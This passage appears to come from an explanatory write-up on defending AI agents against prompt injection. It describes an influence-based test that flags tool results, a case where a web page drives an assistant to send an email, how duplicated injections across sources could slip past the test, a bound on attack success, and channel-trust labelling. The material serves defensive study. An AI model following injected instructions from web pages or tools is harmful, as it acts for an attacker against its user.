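The defence flags a tool result as suspicious if its influence exceeds that of the user's request by an adjustable margin. Suppose the assistant would send Tuesday's email with probability 0.8, which falls to 0.7 without the user's request and to 0.002 without the web page. The influences are about 0.13 and 6.0, so the page is clearly responsible, and a language model then removes the instruction from it. Kim and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on two benchmarks, with little loss of speed or usefulness.

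The number of sources could matter directly here. If two web pages contain the same instruction, removing either one leaves the other in place, so the probability might fall only from 0.8 to 0.75. Each page would then have an influence of 0.06, less than that of the user's request, and the test would miss both without an extra margin. A wider margin would catch them but also flag more harmless content.

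Kim and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task:

T · m · e^−(β+γ).

T is the number of steps, and m is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action when it sees no untrusted content, and γ measures how far the cleaned content favours the right action over a malicious one. The number of channels doesn't appear in the formula. But the proof assumes that γ is positive, which means cleaning has already worked on all the untrusted content combined. An extra channel carrying an undetected injection could make this assumption false.

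In all these systems, someone has to decide, for each channel, who can write to it and what its content may cause the agent to do. Adding a calendar, a shared folder or a memory store means adding another label, and a wrong label can let an attacker in. But the protection doesn't depend on how the model represents the content. If the software marks a new channel as untrusted, and untrusted content can never trigger an email, then the channel gives an attacker no new way to trigger one, whether it carries text, images or sound. For the actions that the policy covers, this comes close to the strongest sense in which safety could be independent of the number of channels. These systems don't protect against a user who asks for weapon designs, because they trust the user's instructions.
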